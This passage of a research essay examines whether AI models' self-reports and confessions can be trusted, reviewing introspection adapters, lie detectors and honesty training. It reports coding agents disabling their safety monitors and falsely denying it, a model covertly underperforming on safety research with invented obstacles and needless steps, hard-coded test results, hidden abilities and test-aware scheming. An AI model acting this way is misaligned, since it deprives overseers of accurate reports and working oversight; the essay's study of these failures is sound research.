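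If an engineer asks the agent whether it would disable a failing test, its answer may therefore describe how it should behave rather than what it would do. A better question is how often coding agents disable failing tests in similar jobs, though she would still need to check the estimate.

### Training a model on its own record

If a model doesn't know its own habits, its developer could try to teach it about them. *Strangers to Themselves* measured how strongly four models tended to answer "yes" regardless of what "yes" meant, then fine-tuned each model on its own record. All four became better at predicting this tendency.

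However, the fine-tuning also changed the tendency, because the same weights produce both a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. Llama's tendency shifted by 27 percentage points on average, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. Gemma's shifted by only 5 points, and its description remained mostly accurate. To be sure that a description was still accurate, a developer would have to measure the model again after training, and perhaps retrain it on the new results, until the behaviour stopped changing.

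Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After Llama was trained, the correlation between its self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge.

### Why the findings differ

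The same researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' training. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general conduct rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. So training can improve the first ability while barely changing the second. The researchers hypothesize that a model already computes something about its next reply when it reads a prompt, and that training can teach it to report that. A model doesn't compute a rate across a thousand different jobs while reading any one prompt.

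Whether a model appears to predict itself best also depends on which other model it is compared with. Binder and colleagues compared each model with another trained to imitate it, which may have learned the task badly. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether changing a prompt would change their answers. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, though another pair of models had some advantage in predicting themselves.

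Even strong models made mistakes on simple questions of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. It predicted that an instruction to create variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" would not make it write a loop. It wrote a loop in two of five attempts without the instruction and in all five with it.

Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that training had made very different, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* mostly examines how one model's behaviour varies between situations. A self-report might reveal that an agent has become broadly malicious without helping anyone decide which jobs to give it.

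Self-reports are poor at distinguishing ordinary models, whose differences are subtler than the ones Vaugrante and colleagues created. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40. For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), which is another reason for caution about using one AI system to vouch for another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that self-reports often failed to rank 25 models correctly, even in scenarios that closely matched the questions.

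Models can have stable habits and still describe many of them inaccurately. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, including when they asked the user questions and whether they stated their assumptions. Each model's habits remained recognisable on a completely different set of tasks, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits measured.

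A self-description can also look accurate because the model has just read it. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in specific tasks and then gave them the tasks. Within a single conversation, statements and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in people. When the question and the task came in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy. It remained for implicit bias, but that link was negative, at least within a single conversation. The more firmly a model said it would avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were.

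The company could use this by having the agent state at the start of each job that it will not disable tests. The statement would then work partly as an instruction, and would not be a forecast that engineers could collect in advance. Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that asking small models to rate a state such as happiness shifted the internal signal for it.

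Success on long tasks is even harder to predict, and agents tend to be too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent, after finishing its work, estimated its chance of success at 77%, when the true rate was 22%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that most models could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. An agent halfway through a database migration may therefore give a worse forecast than it did at the start, even though it has more information.

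### A result that would matter to the company

A convincing experiment would resemble the company's own decision. Engineers would list several dozen kinds of job and ask the agent, in a fresh session, how often it would disable a failing test in each. They would store the answers, run the jobs in separate sessions, and count how often the agent disabled a failing test. They would also ask the agent the same question about coding agents in general, and ask a different agent to predict this one's behaviour.

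Some of the jobs should be of a kind for which nobody has records. The average of other models' behaviour was the best predictor in the table, but it is available only where somebody has already measured those models. In a new situation, the agent's self-report only has to beat the answer to the general question. This standard is easier, but self-reports have not met it so far. It applies in exactly the situations where, on the self-knowledge view, a company has no other evidence.

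*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes a suitable target for warnings during a job: at every step, the agent's confidence should match the probability that the whole job will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It also separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and of how far the agent has got. If long runs usually fail, an agent that lowered its confidence a little at every step would score well without noticing anything about its own work. Engineers could guard against this by comparing several attempts at the same job at the same step and checking whether the agent was less confident in those that later failed.

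The result should also change what engineers do. Suppose the agent will disable a test in 50 of the next 1,000 jobs, and engineers have time to inspect 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the 50. Suppose they would find 25 using a ranking based on other agents' records, and 20 using one based on this agent's own forecasts. If they still find only 25 using a ranking that combines both sources, the company gains nothing by asking the agent, even though its forecasts alone double the number found by chance. If they find 35, the forecasts contain information about the agent that engineers could not have learned from the other agents' records.

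## Can self-reports be trained and checked against known facts?

If models don't describe their own habits well by default, developers may be able to train them to. This training requires examples of correct descriptions, which nobody has for most of a model's traits. Researchers get around this by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Because the researchers chose the trait, they can check whether a model's reports about it are correct. However, a method that finds deliberately trained faults may miss the unintended ones that companies worry about.

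### How an introspection adapter works

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single add-on that gets many models to describe what they have learned. They first made 682 altered copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own small adapter that gave it a particular habit. One copy mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, another added errors when someone asked it to fix their spelling, and a third played down fire risks.

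They then attached the same second adapter to every copy and trained it to make each copy describe its own habit when asked general questions, such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" Because the questions and this adapter were the same for every copy, the right answer had to come from the differences between the copies.

At this stage the adapter still produced many invented habits. To reduce them, the researchers collected reports from copies they had held back, and an AI judge scored each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They trained the adapter to favour reports that scored 7 or more over reports that scored at least two points lower. They also trained it to favour the true description of a copy over descriptions of unrelated habits.

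### What the adapters found

AuditBench is a set of 56 models with 14 concerning behaviours between them, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Its makers also trained the models to deny these behaviours. An AI investigator questions each model, uses any extra tool the researchers supply, and lists ten guesses at its behaviour. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right. With an introspection adapter, 59% of investigations succeeded, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations.

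That is a modest lead, and allowing ten guesses makes success easier. If each successful list contained one right guess, about 94% of all the guesses would be wrong, and an engineer would have to test each one to find the right ones.

The adapter also worked on some models very unlike those it was trained on. Nine models refused harmful requests written in plain English but obeyed those written in code. In 58% of attempts, the reports revealed that the model failed to refuse harmful requests. This happened at least once for seven of the nine models, but the reports never mentioned the code.

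A harder case was a Llama version of the model with a hidden motive. This version had 52 odd habits. Its answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never its aim of getting high marks from a flawed scoring program. This omission is serious because an engineer who knew the aim could predict habits that weren't on the list.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on two models from an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to detect them. None of the ten detection methods used in that exercise worked reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the two models' answers included a claim of hiding abilities in some way, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that had other faults.

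At these rates, a model that hides its abilities is about twice as likely to say it does as a model that doesn't hide them. If one agent in ten hid its abilities, then by Bayes' rule a single such answer would raise the chance that an agent was hiding them from 10% to about 19%. An answer that didn't mention hiding abilities would lower it only to about 8%. An engineer could learn more by asking many times and comparing rates, since the two models that hide their abilities made the claim more often than any model that doesn't. But two models are too few to establish how often such a model would stand out.

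Another result, from Shenoy and colleagues, matters more for commercial agents. They tested whether models with an adapter would describe two planted habits, one of which was hard-coding the expected test results for an impossible programming problem and presenting this as a complete solution. When they planted the habits after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of answers described them. The figures fell to 8% and 10% when the habits were already in the base model during the adapter's training. This is still an improvement, since neither model described its habit without an adapter. But the adapter appears to work best on habits added after it was trained, and many of an agent's faults may date from its original training.

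### Confessions with nothing to confess

Adapters also cause models to report habits they don't have. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of these false reports, especially from the original model with no planted habit, which tends to report habits from the adapter's training set.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight versions of a Qwen model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each question five times and counted a hit if any answer described the behaviour. The adapter scored a hit on every question for the version that slipped French phrases into its English, but on none for the version that switched to French entirely. At least 99% of the answers for that second version confidently described some other behaviour. The hit rate for the French phrases also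 fell from near-perfect to almost zero when the researchers changed only the technical settings of the fine-tuning that had trained in the behaviour.

Kutsyk and Zieliński were promoting a rival method, which trains a new adapter for each model using that model's own training data. Its average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and 29% of its answers described invented behaviours, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. They also tested the method on one model at several points as it learned to switch to French. The hit rate was at most 8% when the model had barely learned the habit and over 50% once it had learned it. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports were not just a summary of the data. However, a company that buys an agent rarely has the agent's training data, so it would depend on the developer to run the test.

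Models can make false confessions even without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an unaltered Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four AuditBench traits it had not been trained to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been partly true, since one of the traits was inventing citations, which most language models do occasionally. Still, anyone counting a Llama model's confessions needs to know how many an unaltered Llama would make.

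A detailed self-report can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned only from a harmless model. It still produced confessions of specific, sinister-sounding goals, generally about maximising engagement and collecting data. The details depended largely on the question, so rewording it could expose a false confession.

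### Training a model to own up

A developer can also train the model itself to admit its faults, instead of attaching an adapter to a finished model. OpenAI has trained models to write a separate confession after each answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, and the trained models seldom failed to confess misbehaviour. Rewarding honesty separately removes one reason to lie, because a model that cheated loses nothing by admitting it. But someone still has to judge whether each confession is honest, so the training can only cover misbehaviour that the judge can recognise.

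Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted the error when asked. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective it was told to keep confidential, such as booking flights only on American Airlines regardless of price.

Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets admitted with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Finding out what the secret was proved harder, and the interviews recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

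Surprisingly, practice with trivia carried over to secret agendas. But the agenda was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. The model admitted to having the objective whether or not it had achieved it. The experiment therefore tested candour and provides little evidence about whether an agent would know of a habit it picked up in training.

Dietz and colleagues tested the second kind of case. They trained an adapter that stays off while a model answers a question, then turns on to review the answer. On the Llama model with the hidden motive, the reviewer flagged 96.6% of the answers that showed one of the planted biases and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama reading the same answers caught only 46.1% of the biased ones. The method worked just as well when the researchers left out all training examples about exploiting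 a scoring program.

The reviewer may not have had access to why the model wrote each answer. The altered model had learned what the biases were and ordinary Llama hadn't, so the reviewer might have recognised them in text from any source. A fairer comparison would give ordinary Llama a list of the biases. The most accurate version of the reviewer, at 96% overall, reprocessed the whole conversation with the adapter switched on. Versions that used the model's original activations were 85% to 87% accurate overall.

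The reviewer was very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can make up a figure without registering that it is false. If so, the model would have nothing to disclose in a self-report.

### Descriptions that keep up with the model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which a model's description of itself changes along with its behaviour during training. They recorded a small Qwen model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "Hint: A". They then trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. Every training example described the model as it was before this training. The researchers also penalised changes in the model's answers, which reduced the drift in its behaviour but didn't stop it.

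On 79% of the questions where the original and trained models behaved differently, the trained model's descriptions fitted its new behaviour better than the original behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories on Reddit and 63% for refusing requests. Without the penalty, the descriptions fitted the original behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between pairs of questions. Swaps that changed the model's answer tended to also change its description. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. The model seems to use much of the same computation to answer a question and to describe how it would answer.

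When the researchers mixed friendly conversations into the training data, the model became more inclined to agree with users, and its descriptions changed to match, even though it had been given no new examples of correct descriptions. This would be useful to a developer who keeps updating an agent. But each model learned to describe only one kind of influence, and it is not yet known whether broader training would work as well.

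The developer would still have to check each version. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, and the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%. Even a change that affected only how the computer rounded its sums could move that share from 19% to 85%.

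The training rewarded correct solutions but neither rewarded nor penalised admissions of failure, so nothing kept those admissions consistent. Feng and colleagues made them much more consistent by penalising drift on failed answers, although the small model then solved fewer puzzles. A company's evidence that its agent admits failures may no longer hold after the next update, even if the agent's work looks as good as before.

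### Looking for a shared cause

When nobody knows the truth about a model, an investigator needs some other sign that its report is grounded. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues created a good setting to look for one. They trained models to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences, without stating those preferences in the training. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and very little about its price. In a separate session, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each of five attributes. Because the preferences are random, the model can't use common sense to guess the weights.

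Singh and colleagues summarise results for two models, whose reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 in subjects left out of the training. It also raised them for preferences that nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. This is some of the best evidence that practice on planted traits can improve reports about natural ones, though the traits were only weights on a short list of attributes.

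In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau use the same setting to test grounding without reading the report. They saved a Qwen model at two points in its training. At the first, its choices followed the planted preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By the second, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though nobody had trained the model to report. They then trained small adapters for new characters on top of each version. This gave them 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one faithful and one unfaithful reporter in each pair.

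Next they estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices, and separately how much it contributed to its reports. If **c** and **r** are the two lists of contributions, then

similarity = (**c** · **r**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**r**‖)

The score is 1 when the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 when the two patterns are unrelated. A grounded report should score higher, because whatever causes the choice also causes the report. The average score was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

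The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour this restored. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount, so the overlap is causal, not just a by-product of the scoring.

The test can't yet be used on a single agent, because scores varied widely within each group. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time. Also, all the faithful models were built on the later version and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions might explain part of the gap. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier version, similarity still tended to rise with report accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.20.

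A model's self-reports can also be accurate without being grounded in the process they describe. The researchers suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be such a "correct confabulator". An engineer who checked its reports only against its choices would not detect this.

### Self-knowledge or an outside reading?

A model with an introspection adapter might report that it favours one country. It is debatable whether the model is reporting on itself or the adapter is reading the model from outside, as a probe would.

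Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out information that the model already has in a usable form. The smallest possible kind of adapter, attached at one layer, performed 69% as well as the full one. Adding a fixed pattern at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Something so simple could hardly contain a method for working out hundreds of different habits, so most of the computation must happen in the model. But they don't claim that this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, which requires privileged access.

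Having the information isn't quite the same as knowing it. A blood test can reveal that a woman is anaemic from information already in her body, but she didn't know it before the test. A better sign of self-knowledge would be that the model uses the information when the adapter is off. Suppose an agent disables failing tests but avoids doing so in projects where someone compares test counts. Information about the habit would then already be affecting its decisions, and the adapter would only put that information into words.

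A company deciding whether to believe the report can mostly ignore this question, because an outside reading with a good record of accuracy is good evidence. The question matters for the argument about untested situations, which depends on the agent noticing problems while it works. An adapter that is switched on only during audits can't make the agent stop before it deletes a database.

### Faults that nobody planted

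In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried the method on changes that people may have caused by accident. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals, so they measured how each version's responses to harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud.

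They trained adapters to report these changes in nine of the categories, then tested the adapters on new models, new categories, or both. They also designed an improved adapter that receives the change in activations caused by the fine-tuning as a separate input. The table gives average scores out of 100, combining accuracy with a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

| Method | New models | New categories | Both new |
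|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Improved adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

In the last column, which is closest to the company's situation, the standard adapter barely beat always giving the most common answer. The improved adapter did only a little better. Probes did about as well as adapters overall, so these scores give little reason to think the models could access anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't get from their activations. Unlike probes, though, adapters can describe a change in words.

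Shenoy and colleagues found a similar limit. As they increased the number of categories of planted habits in the training from one to seven, correct reports of new habits from the same collection rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, correct reports rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. Including models that played harmless experts in the training cut correct reports of AuditBench's misaligned behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards harmless habits.

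People can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water and then rely on it at temperatures in between because they know the liquid expands steadily. Nobody has a comparable theory of self-reports. Researchers could still measure how quickly their accuracy falls as the test cases become less like the training cases, moving from new habits to new ways of acquiring them and then to natural faults. If accuracy levelled off well above that of the best outside method, researchers would have some reason to rely on reports about unfamiliar faults, but in Yoshida and colleagues' results it mostly keeps falling.

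Developers keep finding natural faults in their own models, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian, and they can check self-reports against these known faults. A developer could take 20 old versions with such faults, attach an adapter whose training included none of these faults, and ask each version what was wrong with it. Graders would compare the reports with the known faults and also score reports from versions without them, to see how often the method invented a fault. If 14 of the 20 reports were right, the true success rate would probably be between 48% and 85%.

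Somebody would already have found all 20 of those faults by other means. The faults that matter most to the company are those every other method misses, and self-reports may well miss them too. A test of grounding could help with those faults because it doesn't require anyone to know the answer, but researchers would first have to make it reliable enough to use on a single model.

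## Would a system that knows itself tell the truth?

Suppose researchers built a coding agent that knew all its own faults, including those that every other method misses. A company using it would still need the agent to report them. A witness can remember a car crash perfectly and lie about who was driving. If AI systems can also lie about what they know, verified self-knowledge isn't enough for trust, even if it is necessary.

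### Accurate wherever anyone can check

The argument has four premises:

1. Competence and sincerity are separate, so a system can know the truth about itself without reporting it.
2. Testers can verify self-reports only on questions they can answer by some other means.
3. A system that knows itself and its situation well may be able to tell which questions those are.
4. It may have a motive, or a habit from training, that leads it to mislead people on the rest.

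In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, 70 know themselves and report honestly, 25 don't know themselves, and 5 know themselves but mislead people whenever nobody can check. A perfect test of self-knowledge removes the 25 but passes the 5 that mislead, so their share rises from 5% of the original group to 6.7% of those remaining. More tests of self-knowledge would not lower that share.

The second premise needs some qualification. An agent that answers a thousand checkable questions about itself correctly has been sincere on those questions as well as knowledgeable. The boundary also matters less if the agent can't predict which answers someone will check. If it misleads people in 5% of its answers and engineers check 60 at random, they have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But nobody can look up why an agent preferred one fix to another, and the agent can probably recognise that.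 (If testers verified its self-knowledge by reading its activations, they have learned nothing about what it will say.)

The other premises are about how AI systems behave. OpenAI published two reports in autumn 2026 that bear on them.

### A false denial

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-6 Astra that was copying part of one program into another inside OpenAI in early October. The agent dropped the monitor that watches for misbehaviour, although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. It then reported that the work was done but did not mention dropping the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

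According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), Astra had noticed that the new code left out the monitor, and had even judged this a good result. That supports the first premise, because Astra had the information and gave an answer that contradicted it. It isn't conclusive, because information an agent used earlier may not affect a later answer. According to the article, Astra also said it had not removed the monitor *in operation*, so Astra may have been thinking of the original program rather than the copy, though OpenAI calls the answer false.

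A second agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, misled a researcher without saying anything untrue. The researcher had told it not to post messages in Slack. The agent treated this as a reason to switch off safety alerts, then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. A test that scored its statements for accuracy would not have detected the problem.

CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two possible reasons why the agents did this, overzealous obedience and a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation.

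### Worse work on safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly bad at safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings OpenAI published in November.

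To measure the problem, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then excluded some kinds of run to see where Astra's gap came from.

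| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without written decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without even brief ethical doubts | 0.75 |

So ethical doubt was associated with most of the gap, though this doesn't prove that the doubt caused it. Runs in which Astra had written down a decision to withhold help account for very little of the gap. In the other runs, Astra may have made such a decision without writing it down. Or its doubts may have made its work worse without its registering any decision, in which case it lacked self-knowledge but wasn't being insincere. The second explanation would support the view that self-knowledge is what matters.

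The clearest evidence of insincerity comes from employees' everyday use. Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. In these rare cases, Astra's knowledge of its own behavior did not lead it to disclose what it was doing. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

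The fourth premise doesn't require a grand plan. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, who thinks the model may simply find these tasks "sketchy" and not want to refuse openly. Many of them look dangerous, such as training another model to evade a monitor. Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, partly because telling Astra to be careful widened the performance gap by half, but it cannot rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

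OpenAI has had similar trouble with later models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found problems, including that the model did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done. According to OpenAI's own summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

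### Can a detector catch a lie?

A company that can't assume a model is sincere might try to detect when it is lying. *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tests four lie detectors. It counts a statement as a lie only if the statement is false and the model believes it is false.

The first detector is another language model that reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, and rates how likely it is that the model lied. The second is a probe that reads the activations while the model writes its reply. The third follows the reply with the question "did you lie in the last message?" and applies a probe to the activations behind the yes or no, so it could catch a lying model even if the model answers no. The last follows the reply with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards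 each answer.

The researchers first instructed 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, to lie about trivia they knew. All four lie detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between model capability and detector accuracy. This is encouraging because more capable models might have been harder to catch. But the researchers didn't tell the models to hide their lies from the detector that reads their reasoning.

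Researchers trained 13 models to lie without being told to, and checked that each held the belief it was denying. One type had learned that the user was a woman and that it should deny knowing this. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female but replied that it had no information. Another type deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English and denied doing so. These results show that a model can use a fact about itself while denying it, but not how often lying arises naturally, because these models were trained to lie.

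The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 after the training, so they retained some signal, and part of the failure came from where the researchers had set the cut-off.

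The detector that reads written reasoning scored much higher on the trained liars, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the hidden belief showed up in the reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the same detector scored 0.53 even for lies told on instruction. The detector may also become less dependable, because OpenAI has found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning when testers told them to.

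Poor self-knowledge in a model also makes lie detectors harder to train and test. Researchers need examples of lies and honest answers, and an easy way to get them is to ask a model about a fault they planted and label every denial a lie. But if the model doesn't know about the fault, its denial is an honest mistake. Its activations then contain no sign of lying, so even a perfect detector would be marked wrong for finding none. A detector trained on such labels may learn to flag something other than lying.

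This seems to happen with Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier experiments used. The researchers questioned the version of Llama that had been given a hidden motive to exploit its scoring program. It admitted to having a hidden objective but denied that anyone had trained it to exploit flaws in scoring. It also claimed a secret objective of taking over the world, which nobody had given it. The original Llama, with no planted motive, also said it had a hidden objective. The researchers therefore couldn't use either the admissions or the denials as reliable labels.

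To avoid this, researchers must first establish what a model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on models whose lies show up somewhere. The researchers conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but cannot support a claim such as "this model is at least 95% likely to have no hidden goal".

### Trained denials

Training can also determine what a model says about itself on questions where nobody knows the truth. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models denied having preferences or experiences, using about 40 conversations with each. DeTure asked each model to choose a creative-writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment". The model then wrote the piece, described the quality of its thinking while writing, and rated that thinking on 16 scales, such as automatic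 to intentional.

Overall, models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences, when the conversation ended, in 18.0%. Rates varied widely between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models made each denial 82% to 95% of the time, while Meta's Llama models almost never made either. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but denied having experiences in 85%.

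All these models are broadly similar programs trained on much of the same text, so it is unlikely that Qwen models lack experiences and Llama models have them. More likely, the developers trained their models to answer differently, though DeTure infers this from the pattern of answers and did not observe the training. If so, at least some models would give the same answer whether or not they had experiences.

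The denials may still be true, and a model that readily describes its experiences may also have learned to do so. The final survey also cited research on introspection and presented honest self-report as the desired response, which may have encouraged models to claim experiences. DeTure says that models that deny having preferences reveal them by choosing prompts, but the instructions asked them to choose one. The study measures whether a model's statements are consistent with each other, since there is no known truth to check them against.

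DeTure also argues that a model trained to misdescribe itself on this subject can't be trusted to describe itself on any other. The argument rests mainly on evidence that training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. That is a reason to test for spillover, but this study didn't. An agent might recite a stock denial about its feelings and still report accurately which tests it ran.

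### Could honesty training close the gap?

A defender of the self-knowledge view can reply that developers can train for sincerity. If they reward true self-reports on thousands of different questions whose answers they can check, a model may learn a general habit of reporting what it detects about itself, because that is simpler than learning one policy for checkable questions and another for the rest.

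Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered situations well outside the training examples.

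But the same experiments support the third premise. The models often wrote that they were probably in a test. Covert actions increased when researchers removed this awareness from the written reasoning and decreased when they added it, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested. Further training that rewarded only performance also brought some of the deception back.

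Whether honesty lasts depends partly on what it costs. Suppose admitting a fault loses a model *c* points of reward, and concealing it brings a penalty of *P* points if someone finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Training then favours concealment whenever

*c* > *q* × *P*

If a system loses 10 points for an admission and 100 for being caught concealing, concealment gives it a higher expected score whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Where nobody can check, that chance is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter concealment. The developer can then remove the incentive to conceal only by not deducting points for admissions, as OpenAI tried to do by rewarding confessions separately from the task.

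Astra's training may have rewarded the model for quietly withholding help. The gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that in certain tests, one of the programs scoring the model's answers gave higher scores to quiet withholding than to either an open refusal or full help. OpenAI doesn't know whether that program caused the gap to grow, but a developer can check scoring programs for this bias before training starts.

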